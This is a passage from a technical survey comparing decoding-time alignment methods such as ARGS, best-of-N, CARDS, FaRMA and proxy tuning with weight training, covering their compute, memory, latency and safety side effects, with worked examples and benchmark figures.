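| Lin and Zhang, 2026 | fine-tuning, RLHF | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Chittepu and colleagues, 2026 | RLHF, DPO | yes | – | yes | – | user groups |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2026 | PPO, GRPO, DPO | yes | yes | – | yes | – |

Cost is the only reason all six papers share, yet none of them gives a figure in GPU-hours or money when stating the case. *ARGS* lists settings for the PPO run it compares itself with, including a batch size of 32 and a limit of 256 tokens, and names two types of GPU, but doesn't report how long the run took. It does report that its own method made generation with a 2.7-billion-parameter model take 1.9 times as long. Without the training time, a reader can't work out how many answers it would take for the extra generation time to exceed the time spent on training.

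That PPO run also wasn't especially large, with a policy of 1.3 billion parameters and a reward model of 350 million. By the earlier memory accounting, the models would take about 45 GB, not counting intermediate results, even with a critic as large as the policy. That fits on one of the 80 GB GPUs Khanov and colleagues list. The experiment doesn't show that PPO is out of reach at larger sizes, though it may be.

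Rashid and colleagues argue that training a reward model should take fewer resources than PPO or DPO, even when the reward model is as large as the policy, because it involves no other network. PPO needs extra models, and even DPO needs the reference model.

Hosseini et al. and Lin and Zhang also cite the need for data as a drawback of training, but a reward or preference model that steers decoding needs such data too.

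### One model, several rewards

Liu and colleagues showed in 2021 that one frozen model could be steered toward opposite goals. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. At each decoding step, they subtracted the negative copy's token scores from the positive copy's, multiplied the difference by a weight α, and added the result to the frozen base model's scores. The base model alone continued neutral prompts positively 50% of the time. This rose to 94% with α = 3.2 and fell to 4% with α = −3.2. Switching between the two goals only required changing the sign of α, whereas PPO would have needed two training runs and produced two sets of weights.

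The text became less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, rose from 29 to 46 in both directions.

Keeping one model can also save memory if the reward models are small. Khanov and colleagues guided models of up to 2.7 billion parameters with reward models of 125 and 350 million. At 2 bytes per parameter, ten separately trained copies of a 2.7-billion-parameter model would take 54 GB, while one frozen copy and ten 350-million-parameter reward models would take 12.4 GB. The savings disappear if each reward model is as large as the policy. Training only a small set of added weights, as Santacroce and colleagues did, would also reduce the savings.

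Sometimes a new requirement changes only a single number. Chittepu and colleagues use a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harmfulness, and look for the policy with the best KL-penalised reward whose average harmfulness stays within a budget. For a suitable multiplier $\lambda$, the solution is the familiar tilted distribution with a combined score:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

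Raising $\lambda$ never raises the average harmfulness, so a binary search over $\lambda$, using a small set of prompts, can find the value that meets the budget.

Suppose someone asks about a drug dose, and the reference model is equally likely to give a blunt answer, with reward 2 and harmfulness 1, or a cautious one, with reward 1 and harmfulness 0. At $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the blunt answer has probability 0.73, so average harmfulness is also 0.73. At $\lambda = 1$, the answers have equal combined scores and are equally likely, so the average falls to 0.50. At $\lambda = 2$, it falls to 0.27. To lower the limit on average harmfulness from 0.50 to 0.27, a developer aligning the model at decoding time changes $\lambda$ from 1 to 2, whereas a trained policy would need another training run.

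The calibration is exact only for methods that sample and score whole answers. Chittepu and colleagues call it a heuristic when it is applied to token-level methods, and they warn that it may be inaccurate if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. The budget also limits only the average harm, so a single answer can still be very harmful.

If a new requirement has no reward model yet, someone has to train one. Rashid and colleagues criticise PPO and DPO because the language model needs retraining whenever the preference data change, but the reward model then needs retraining too. They say that Controlled Decoding also fits a value function to rollouts from the base model, so changing either the reward or the base model means fitting it again. Decoding-time alignment therefore avoids retraining only when a suitable reward model already exists. Otherwise, it requires retraining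 a different network, often a smaller one, instead of the language model.

A frozen model also lets the developer choose the strength of alignment for each request. In *ARGS*, a weight $w$ multiplies the reward, and setting $w$ to zero restores ordinary decoding. For a method that samples whole answers exactly, $w$ would correspond to $1/\beta$. One model could then produce the three optimal policies in the egg example, at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, by setting $w$ to 1, 2 and 10, whereas PPO would need a separate training run for each.

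Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with the weight $w$ up to a point and then declined, and that answers became less relevant to their prompts when $w$ was too large. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens with a good immediate score at the expense of the whole answer. Their main comparisons used one weight for every prompt within each family of models, 1.5 for LLaMA and 2 for OPT. They showed that the strength is adjustable, but not that adjusting it for each request improves the answers.

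### Users with different preferences

Switching rewards could let one model serve each user according to that user's preferences. Storing a separate 14 GB copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for every user would be impractical, but storing a few weights per user for combining shared reward models would take almost no space. Yang and Klein combined several attribute predictors this way in 2021, though to control text rather than to suit individual users.

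The evidence for personalisation itself is thin. Chittepu and colleagues mention that developers may have to repeat training for different user populations, and Khanov and colleagues mention changing user requirements, but both groups' experiments use the same reward for everyone. A working system would also have to learn each person's preferences, probably from very few comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues address the related problem that a group's preferences may not fit any single score. Suppose three people rank a brief, a thorough and a friendly answer from best to worst. Ana's order is brief, thorough, friendly; Ben's is thorough, friendly, brief; and Chloe's is friendly, brief, thorough. Two of the three prefer brief to thorough, two prefer thorough to friendly, and two prefer friendly to brief. No reward model can reproduce these majority preferences, because "brief" would have to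 score higher than itself.

Hosseini and colleagues' method samples several answers and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no sampled answer would beat the pick more than half the time, according to the preference model. Here each of the three answers would have a probability of one third. This is a reasonable compromise for the group, but it gives Ana no better chance of a brief answer than Ben. Hosseini and colleagues also cite several training methods that aim for the same kind of equilibrium, so disagreement among users is a reason to replace the single score whether or not the weights are frozen.

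### Limited hardware and closed models

For a small institution, peak memory can matter more than total compute. A frozen policy and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each take 28 GB and fit on one 80 GB GPU, whereas GRPO at that size takes 140 GB and PPO takes 252 GB. This difference can determine whether a laboratory can align the model at all, even if every answer then takes more compute.

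Training the steering models can take little compute. Krause and colleagues needed less than a day on one GPU for their smaller ones. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs in about three minutes on one GPU, using about 650 toxic comments and an equal amount of non-toxic text, and reduced toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi. Those results concern a narrow goal and models from 2019, so we can't infer from them how much training a steering model for general helpfulness would need.

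Many institutions cannot obtain the weights at any price. Hosseini and colleagues point out that outsiders can use models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 only through an interface. Decoding-time methods differ greatly in what they need from that interface.

Token-level guidance needs the model's probabilities for the next token. In 2021, Liu and colleagues could steer Ada, a version of GPT-3, because OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 11%. But they could choose only among those 100 tokens, and anyone choosing tokens through the interface has to send the text back after each one to get the next probabilities. Their continuations were at most 20 tokens long, whereas a 500-token answer would take 500 requests.

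Decoding-time guidance that relies on the model's token probabilities cannot work through an interface that returns only text, as many commercial ones do. This excludes *ARGS*, which ranks the model's most likely tokens, and Lin and Zhang's method, which uses the whole distribution to find where the model is uncertain. GeDi also requires the guide and the guided model to divide text into the same tokens.

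Quamar and colleagues generate an answer in blocks and keep the best-scoring candidate for each block. Their method needs no probabilities, but it does need an interface that can continue a partial answer. Best-of-N and the method of Hosseini and colleagues need only complete samples and a reward or preference model that the outsider runs. Lack of access is therefore a good reason to sample whole answers, but it weakens the case for most token-level methods.

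It also supports adding to training more than replacing it. Khanov and colleagues list GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the models whose developers used RLHF. An outsider who applies best-of-N to such a model starts from answers that the developer's training has already improved.

### Side effects of training

Training for one purpose may damage other abilities or weaken earlier safety behaviour, and leaving the weights alone avoids that risk. For example, the GRPO run by Latif and colleagues lowered accuracy in mathematics by five points and barely changed safety. They also compared Qwen2.5-3B with VibeThinker-3B, which its developers made by training Qwen2.5-3B for reasoning. On 200 harmful requests, 15.4% of VibeThinker's responses were unsafe, against 10.5% of the original model's. That training combined many techniques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

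Their results for OLMo 3, an open family of models with released versions from several stages of training, are more informative. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe on two sets of harmful requests:

| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after demonstrations | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
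| Think, after demonstrations | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Training made the model much safer than its base version, and most of the gain came from training on demonstrations. The later stages reversed some of that gain, most visibly in the Instruct model on AILuminate. In both branches, the DPO stage that followed the demonstrations raised the unsafe rate, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench.

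This affects which model to freeze, because the reference model in decoding-time alignment is normally the one trained on demonstrations. Freezing the Instruct model at that point would have kept the lower unsafe rate, but without whatever it gained from the later stages.

The training objective appears to affect safety a great deal. Some OLMo versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without demonstrations. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow instructions had an unsafe rate of 10.3%, while the version trained on general tasks had a rate of 55.7%, well above the base model's. Latif and colleagues caution that the released versions differ in their data as well as their objectives, and they do not claim that training for reasoning has a general causal effect.

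Frozen weights do not guarantee unchanged behaviour either. The same authors tested four sizes of Qwen3 with visible reasoning switched on and off, without changing the weights. At every size, the model gave unsafe final answers more often with reasoning on. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, although the second increase was not statistically significant.

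Steering with a reward can also have side effects. In one example from *ARGS*, a user asks which materials to look for in a winter glove. Without steering, the model's output is a question about what a winter glove is. With steering, the output is a recommendation for leather, followed by seven sentences in a row that begin with "They are also". Unlike damage from training, this side effect goes away when the developer sets the reward's weight to zero.

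## How decoding-time methods steer a frozen model

The formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives a probability for each complete answer, but a language model generates one token at a time. To sample from $\pi^*$ with frozen weights, a decoder has to change the probability of each candidate token before the rest of the answer is known. The formula implies an exact rule for this, but the rule depends on a quantity that would take far too much computation to calculate. Chittepu and colleagues point out that reward-guided methods differ mainly in the score they use in its place. A few inference-time methods don't need such a score, including power sampling, which sharpens the model's own distribution, and Training-Free GRPO, which changes the prompt.

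### The exact rule for one token

Take the text written so far and one candidate for the next token. Under $\pi^*$, the candidate's probability is the total probability of all answers that continue with it, divided by the total probability of all answers that begin with the text so far. Each total equals the reference model's probability of the opening, times the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the completions the reference model would write, divided by $Z(x)$. In the ratio, $Z(x)$ and the probability of the shared opening cancel:

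$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\beta) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\beta) \mid x, y_{<t}\big]}$$

The *soft value function* $V$ puts these averages on the same scale as the reward:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{completions} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales, and the rule becomes

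$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(V(x, y_{\le t})/\beta\big)$$

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, use this rule for a broad class of generative models that includes language models with a maximum answer length. They also explain that $V$ is the best score on the penalised objective that any policy could still reach from the current point. Before the first token of the egg example, at $\beta = 1$, $V$ is $\log 1.75 = 0.56$, the score the optimal policy got earlier. At the end of an answer, there is nothing left to average over, so $V$ equals the reward.

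For intermediate $\beta$, $V$ lies between the average and the highest reward of the possible completions. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, the reference model follows one token with an answer of reward 6 half the time and an answer of reward −6 the other half. It always follows a different token with an answer of reward 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, and the highest are 6 and 4. At $\beta = 1$, the soft values are 5.3 and 4, so the exact rule favours the risky token. This works because the decoder will also steer the later tokens and will reach the good answer more than 99.99% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, steering is so weak that the bad answer would still follow the risky token 23% of the time. That token's soft value drops to 1.7, so the rule favours the safe one.

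We could estimate $V$ by letting the reference model finish the answer many times. With ten candidate tokens at each step and eight completions per candidate, a 500-token answer would require generating about 10 million tokens, and no practical method does this. Chittepu and colleagues describe the exact next-token distribution as intractable and say that token-level methods do not match it.

Madhow and colleagues prove that decoding with estimated values comes close to $\pi^*$ if the estimates are good, but the guarantee weakens quickly as alignment gets stronger. Their bound multiplies the estimation error by $\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(2B)$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of $r/\beta$. For rewards between −2 and 2, this factor is 27 at $\beta = 1$ and about 1,500 at $\beta = 0.5$. This is a worst-case bound and actual errors may be far smaller, so researchers mostly need experiments to tell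 whether an approximation is good enough.

### Sampling whole answers

Best-of-N avoids the problem by scoring only finished answers, for which $V$ equals the reward. The model writes N answers independently, the reward model scores each one, and the decoder returns the highest-scoring one. Soft best-of-N replaces the last step with a weighted random choice.

The error comes from the limited number of samples. In the egg example, four samples usually miss the best answer, while 64 include it 96% of the time. Even 64 samples will almost never include an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts.

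Returning the best of N samples also limits how far the output distribution can move from the reference model. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use a known upper bound on the KL divergence between the two, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The bound is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.17 for N = 64, so drawing sixteen times as many samples raises it by only about 2.5 nats. They note that best-of-N still often gets more reward than training does at a given KL divergence, and they cite a proof that it almost samples from the optimal distribution.

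With a policy and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, writing and scoring one 500-token answer takes 14 trillion operations. Best-of-64 takes 896 trillion, compared with 7 trillion for ordinary sampling. The waiting time grows much less than the number of operations if the GPU would otherwise be nearly idle, since it can write the 64 answers together. A server that already fills its batches with other users' requests doesn't have this advantage.

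### Scoring candidate tokens

*ARGS* steers at every token, with the following steps:

1. The language model reads the text so far and computes its scores for the next token.
2. The decoder keeps the $k$ most likely candidates, usually ten.
3. It appends each candidate to the text, and the reward model scores each of the $k$ results.
4. It adds $w$ times the reward to the language model's own score for the candidate.
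5. It picks the candidate with the highest sum, or draws one at random with probabilities based on the sums, and goes back to the first step.

ARGS replaces $1/\beta$ in the exact rule with $w$, and $V$ with the reward of the unfinished text. The reward model was trained only on complete answers, so its scores for unfinished text may be unreliable.

Suppose the decoder is about to write the first word about the egg, and $w$ is 1.5. The three possible answers start with "It", "Eight" and "Six", and the reward model scores these one-word openings 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6.

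| | "It" | "Eight" | "Six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Log probability | −0.36 | −1.39 | −3.00 |
| Reward of the opening | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ARGS score | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.10 |
| Chance of selection by sampling | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Chance under the exact rule | 25% | 40% | 36% |

The greedy version of ARGS picks "Eight" by a margin of 0.02. The last row uses the true soft values, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, since each opening here allows only one answer. "Six" leads to the best answer, but the reward model's score for that one word doesn't reflect this, so ARGS gives it a fifth of the probability it should have.

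Each additional candidate requires another reward score, but Khanov and colleagues found little difference between using ten candidates and forty. On dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter model, the greedy version had a higher average reward than the sampling version (6.87 versus 6.56) but produced more repetitive text.

### Learning the value of an opening

A reward model trained on complete answers is a convenient substitute for $V$, but a network can also learn the value of unfinished text directly. Mudgal and colleagues call such a network a prefix scorer and propose two ways to train it.

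The first, which they adapt from *FUDGE*, uses rollouts. The frozen model writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. The prefix scorer learns to predict that final score from each prefix of the answer by minimising the squared error. A single rollout is a noisy target because the same prefix could have ended differently, but over many rollouts the predictions settle at the average score for each prefix.

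The second, CD-Q, needs no new rollouts and can train on an existing collection of answers, though the frozen model must still supply its token probabilities during training. An opening's average reward equals the average reward of all the openings one token longer, weighted by the frozen model's probability for each added token. The network's own predictions for the longer openings therefore serve as the target for the shorter one, and only finished answers need an actual reward.

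In both cases the scorer is trained to predict the ordinary average reward rather than the soft value. The average would be right if the decoder steered only one token and the frozen model wrote the rest. When the decoder steers every token, the average undervalues openings that can lead to either very high or very low rewards. In the example with rewards of 6 and −6, Controlled Decoding would choose the safe token even at $\beta = 1$. Mudgal and colleagues' method is exactly optimal for their token-by-token objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the one for whole answers.

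In FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), Rashid and colleagues instead train a network to predict the reward of the best possible completion. Training alternates between the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of complete answers and a loss that pushes the value of each opening towards the highest value among its one-token extensions. If the two values match at every position, the value of an opening equals the reward of the best answer that begins with it.

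FaRMA's value is designed not to depend on the reference model, on the grounds that this is the model to be improved. Under the shared objective, by contrast, an opening is worth less if the reference model is unlikely to finish it well. FaRMA's value is the limit of $V$ as $\beta$ approaches zero, and Controlled Decoding's is the limit as $\beta$ becomes very large. FaRMA can therefore choose an opening because it could lead to a completion that the frozen model almost never writes. The frozen model's token scores count against that completion later, but by then the decoder can no longer change the opening.

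FaRMA's second change, which has a larger effect on computation, is to give the reward model an output layer like a language model's, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. One pass over the text so far then gives the values of all possible next tokens. An ordinary reward model returns one number per text, so ten candidates need ten passes. The second loss also depends on this design, because finding the highest value with an ordinary reward model would take a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary.

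### Accepting or rejecting segments

A decoder can also let the frozen model propose text and reject some of the proposals, rather than adjust the model's probabilities. The model draws a token, and the decoder accepts it with probability $\exp((V - V_{\max})/\beta)$, where $V$ is the token's value and $V_{\max}$ is the highest value any token could have. If the decoder rejects the token, the model draws again. Done exactly, this gives the right distribution, but it can take many draws. At $\beta = 0.5$, the decoder accepts a token two points below the maximum only 1.8% of the time, so the model would have to propose such a token about 55 times, on average, for the decoder to accept it once.

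CARDS (cascade reward sampling), from 2024, makes this practical in two ways. It works on segments of several tokens, which end where the model becomes uncertain about what comes next, and it replaces the maximum with a threshold score. The frozen model writes a segment, and the reward model scores the text up to that point. CARDS accepts the segment if the score reaches the threshold. If the score is lower, CARDS may still accept the segment, with a probability that falls as the shortfall grows or as $\beta$ gets smaller. At $\beta = 0.5$, it accepts a segment half a point below the threshold 37% of the time. After a rejection, the model writes a new segment from the same place. Quamar and colleagues explain that implementations usually also limit the number of attempts and then take the best candidate.

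CARDS calls the reward model once per segment instead of once per candidate token, but it discards much of what the language model writes. How much it discards depends on the threshold. When Rashid and colleagues raised the threshold from 2.08 to 8.5 on a summarisation task, the average reward rose from 1.73 to 2.60, and the time for 100 summaries rose from 17 to 78 minutes. On dialogues, raising it from 4.25 to 8.5 increased the time from 50 to 110 minutes without any gain in reward.

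Madhow and colleagues return to the exact acceptance rule and replace its fixed maximum with a learned one. A small additional function predicts, from the text so far, the highest value the next step is likely to reach, so the decoder rejects fewer proposals when all of them are mediocre. They tested this on LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. For a fixed prompt, they got about the same alignment as best-of-N with 20% to 40% fewer queries to the model. Their theory also covers ordinary left-to-right models, where the saving could differ.

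### Guidance from two small models

The exact rule suggests another source for $V$. Suppose developers have aligned a small model by training it, and the result is close to the optimal policy for that model. Compare its probability for a token with the probability the same small model gave before training. By the formula above, the logarithm of their ratio is the change in $V/\beta$ that the token brings. A pair of small models therefore contains an estimate of the soft value, and the decoder can apply it to a large model:

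$$\log \pi(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t) + \log \pi_{\text{small}}^{\text{tuned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}^{\text{untuned}}(y_t) + \text{constant}$$

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning both use this rule. If training made a small model three times as likely to start with "Six", the large model's probability for "Six" also triples, from 0.05 to 0.15, before rescaling. *DExperts* used a similar rule in 2021, with two small models tuned in opposite directions.

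The estimate describes how the *small* model would finish the answer. If the large model can turn an opening into a good proof but the small one would fail halfway, the correction penalizes that opening. All three models must also split text into the same tokens.

When two guides with 7 billion parameters each steer a model with 70 billion, running the guides adds 20% to the arithmetic per token. Someone still has to train the small model, possibly with PPO, but Mei and colleagues' timings suggest that this takes far less time than training the large one.

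### What each method trains and computes

These methods require "no training" only in the sense that the large model's weights stay the same. All except the small-model approach need a reward model or a network that serves the same purpose, and some need more. The table also gives the computation for one 500-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model, assuming the scoring network also has 7 billion parameters and each guide in proxy tuning has 1 billion.

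| Method | Networks to train | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | none | 7 trillion |
| Best-of-64 | reward model | 896 trillion |
| ARGS, ten candidates | reward model | 77 trillion |
| Controlled Decoding | reward model and prefix scorer | 14 trillion |
| FaRMA | its own scorer, from comparisons | 14 trillion |
| CARDS | reward model | depends on the threshold |
| Proxy tuning | small language model | 9 trillion |

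ARGS needs 77 trillion operations to generate one answer, as many as PPO needs to generate and learn from one during training. ARGS repeats this computation for every answer a user receives, while PPO does it only for the answers it trains on.

Training FaRMA's scorer took no longer than training an ordinary reward model. For summarisation, Rashid and colleagues report that it took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, compared with 90 minutes on the same hardware for the reward model that ARGS used.

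The figure for Controlled Decoding assumes one call to the prefix scorer per token, as Mudgal and colleagues describe. Rashid and colleagues count ten calls per token for the same method, so their version evidently scored each candidate separately. The counts differ because of the network's output layer, but both versions choose tokens by the same rule.

### Measured calls and seconds

Rashid and colleagues timed the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a language model and scoring networks with about 1 billion parameters each. The number of calls is an average per summary, and the time in seconds is their total for 100 summaries divided by 100.

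| Method | Language-model calls | Scorer calls | Total calls | Minutes for 100 | Seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | one per token | – | – | 2 | 1.2 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 657 | 32 | 19 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 663 | 29 | 17 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 338 | 17 | 10 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 107 | 5 | 3 |
| PPO-trained model | one per token | – | – | 2 | 1.2 |

A PPO-trained model is as fast as the unsteered one because it is the same network with different weights. FaRMA takes about two and a half times as long, and ARGS about sixteen times. CARDS makes 305 language-model calls, more than five times the number of tokens in a typical summary by the other methods, which is a rough indication of how much text it discards.

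Every steering method in the table averages between 26 and 30 milliseconds per call, although the number of calls varies by a factor of six. The number of calls therefore explains almost all of the difference in speed. The software also appears to have made the calls one after another, each with a large fixed delay. An A40 can fetch the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model in under 4 milliseconds, so arithmetic and memory can't account for most of the time per call.

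If that is right, a better implementation would change the ranking. Scoring the ten candidates in one batch would reduce ARGS to about 120 calls per summary. At 29 milliseconds each, those calls would take 3.5 seconds, close to FaRMA's 3.

ARGS slowed generation less with the larger model. On dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it took 26 minutes to generate 50 answers, 13 times as long as the unsteered model. With a 7-billion-parameter model on a more varied set of prompts, it took 48 minutes, 9.6 times as long as the unsteered model's 5. This is close to the factor of 11 in the table of operations, as expected when fixed delays matter less. FaRMA took 11 minutes on the same prompts. On the dialogues, halving the size of FaRMA's scorer cut its time from 5 minutes to 3, but also lowered its average reward from 1.80 to 1.41.

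### Two measurements of the same method

Khanov and colleagues also used ten candidates, but reported that generation with ARGS takes only 1.9 times as long. Both measurements can be correct, and most of the gap probably comes from the size of the reward model.

Their language model had 2.7 billion parameters, and their reward models had 125 million or 350 million. They do not specify which reward model they timed. Ten passes through the smaller one involve 1.25 billion parameters, which makes the total 1.5 times that of the language model alone. With the larger one, the ratio is 2.3. The measured ratio of 1.9 falls between these. When the reward model is as large as the language model, as in Rashid and colleagues' tests, the calculated ratio is 11.

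Khanov and colleagues also assume that the reward model caches its intermediate results for the text already written, so that scoring a candidate means processing just one new token. Without a cache, the reward model has to process the prompt and the answer so far again for every candidate. With a 200-token prompt and a 60-token answer, scoring ten candidates per step means processing about 800 tokens with a cache and 138,000 without one. GPUs process many tokens at once, so the slowdown for short texts is smaller than these numbers suggest, but it grows quickly with longer ones.

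It is harder to tell how much batching contributed. Khanov and colleagues suggest scoring the candidates in parallel to reduce the slowdown further, which implies that they did not do this when they measured it. But if each of ten separate calls had carried a fixed delay like the one in the later tests, the slowdown would have been well above 1.9 even with a tiny reward model. Their software may have had smaller delays, or their unsteered baseline may already have been slow.

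The estimate of 1.9 is fair for a large model with a reward model about a tenth of its size, but poor for the equal-sized pairs that later papers often use. A smaller reward model is a real saving only if it judges answers as well as a larger one. In the experiments of Khanov and colleagues, a 125-million-parameter reward model guided about as well as a 350-million-parameter one, though the larger model also graded the answers.

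### Lower-cost search

Several methods reduce this overhead by working on blocks of tokens. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the frozen model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the decoder keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and the model continues from there. This takes a similar amount of computation to best-of-N with N = K, but picking among four continuations in each of ten blocks searches a far larger set of answers than picking among four complete ones. The upper bound on the KL divergence rises accordingly, from 0.64 to 6.4 nats. Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. The decoder can also show the user the first block as soon as it is chosen, while best-of-N shows nothing until all the answers are complete.

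AdaSearch, introduced by Quamar and colleagues in 2025, divides a fixed number of samples among the blocks and gives more to the early ones. In one of their examples with four blocks, a uniform schedule takes three samples of each block, and a decaying schedule takes six, three, two and one, for the same total of twelve. The idea is that the first few words often determine whether an answer will be a refusal or a set of instructions, and later samples can't undo a bad start.

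The researchers compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 at the same sampling budget, on eight models and four sets of prompts. On grade-school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 preferred AdaSearch's answers to those of the unsteered model 77% of the time, against 63% for best-of-30. Best-of-30 did better in only one of the 32 comparisons, mathematics with Pythia-6.9B. The reverse schedule, with more samples for later blocks, did worse than the uniform one on average. Since AdaSearch generally beat best-of-30 at the same budget, a developer could presumably accept a smaller improvement and use fewer samples. However, the budget counts only the generated blocks. Blockwise search also calls the reward model after every block, which adds little computation with the 0.3-billion-parameter model used for harmlessness and much more with the 7-billion-parameter one used for mathematics.

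Other methods start with many samples and drop the weak ones early. Quamar and colleagues group these under the name speculative rejection. If a decoder starts 64 answers and discards the lower-scoring half after each quarter of the length, it writes as much text as 30 complete answers, less than half of what best-of-64 requires. However, it can discard an answer that scores poorly early on but would have scored well once complete.

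The remaining approach changes only a few tokens. In Nudging, a 2025 method that Lin and Zhang describe, a small aligned model supplies tokens where a large unaligned model is unsure, and the large model writes the rest. Lin and Zhang's own method, GGRO, from June 2026, doesn't use the aligned model. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. The first word of the egg answer has an entropy of 0.75 nats, below GGRO's usual threshold of 1.5, so the decoder would not intervene. It would intervene if the choice were among five equally likely tokens, which would have an entropy of 1.61 nats.

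When the language model is uncertain about the next token, GGRO runs a backward pass through the reward model to find which token would raise the reward most, and inserts that token. The language model then continues on its own until it is uncertain again. GGRO repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. It uses the backward pass only to choose tokens, so no weights change.

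The test used 100 harmful requests in which an attacker had already written the beginning of a compliant answer. With the threshold at 1.5, inserted tokens made up 9.7% of the text, and 26% of the attacks succeeded. Raising the threshold to 2.5 reduced insertions to 3.1%, but 38% of the attacks succeeded. Lowering it to 0.5 increased insertions to 16.2%, and 25% still succeeded. Inserting tokens at about a tenth of the positions therefore gave most of the benefit, at least for this kind of attack.

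Fewer interventions do not always mean less time, because each one involves a backward pass and several rewritten segments. Lin and Zhang measured the total time for 100 answers with a language model and a reward model of 8 billion parameters each:

| Minutes for 100 answers | Dialogue | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 212 | 638 | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 201 | 1,092 | 1,293 |
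| CARDS | 92 | 286 | 528 |
| GGRO | 252 | 274 | 367 |

GGRO was the slowest of these four methods on the dialogue answers, which had at most 150 tokens, but the fastest on the two sets of exam questions, where answers are much longer. Lin and Zhang attribute its speed on the longer tasks to a higher entropy threshold there, which leads to fewer interventions per answer. GGRO still needed 3.7 minutes for an average MMLU-Pro answer, and ARGS needed more than 14.

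## The case for changing the weights

A developer pays for training once but pays for guided decoding on every request. Li and colleagues' PPO run, including the earlier steps it built on, took about 1,330 GPU-hours, or roughly $2,660 at $2 per GPU-hour. Spread over a million answers, that is about a quarter of a cent each. Training amortises the search for better answers by doing it in advance and reusing the result in every later answer. It may also lead to answers that a search over the frozen model would hardly ever find, and its effects carry over when someone copies the weights.

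### Serving a trained model

A fine-tuned model runs in ordinary serving software and generates each token as fast as the original model. Guided decoding needs a second network in memory, which leaves less room for other users' answers and makes generation less efficient.

Best-of-N needs no changes to the model, but *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method cuts throughput by a factor of N even if the samples run in parallel. A busy server that could answer 640 requests a minute would answer 10 with best-of-64.

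Delay can rule out best-of-N altogether. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) explains that a live voice system has to start speaking before its answer is finished, so it can't wait to compare complete answers. The paper instead does the selection during training. It takes the model's lowest-scoring turns in real dialogues, samples alternatives, and trains the model with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest. Token-level methods can stream their output, so they avoid this problem, though each token takes longer.

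Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) apply the same reasoning to image generators in *HyperAlign*. They report that optimising a single image at test time can take several minutes or more. They train an extra network that produces a small set of added weights for each prompt. Most of the search then happens in advance, and the image generator stays frozen.

A trained model generates each token at ordinary speed, but training can make its answers longer, and longer answers take more compute for as long as the model is in use. Zhang and colleagues' models learned to write longer answers during GRPO. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that some models trained with DPO or its variant IPO nearly doubled their average answer length.

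### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

In June and July 2024, three groups published methods for getting best-of-N quality from a single sample. The methods train the model to give each answer as often as best-of-N would return it, which is a form of distillation.

That target has an exact formula. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores lower than $y$, and assume that no two answers have the same score. Best-of-N returns $y$ if none of the N samples scores higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$, so

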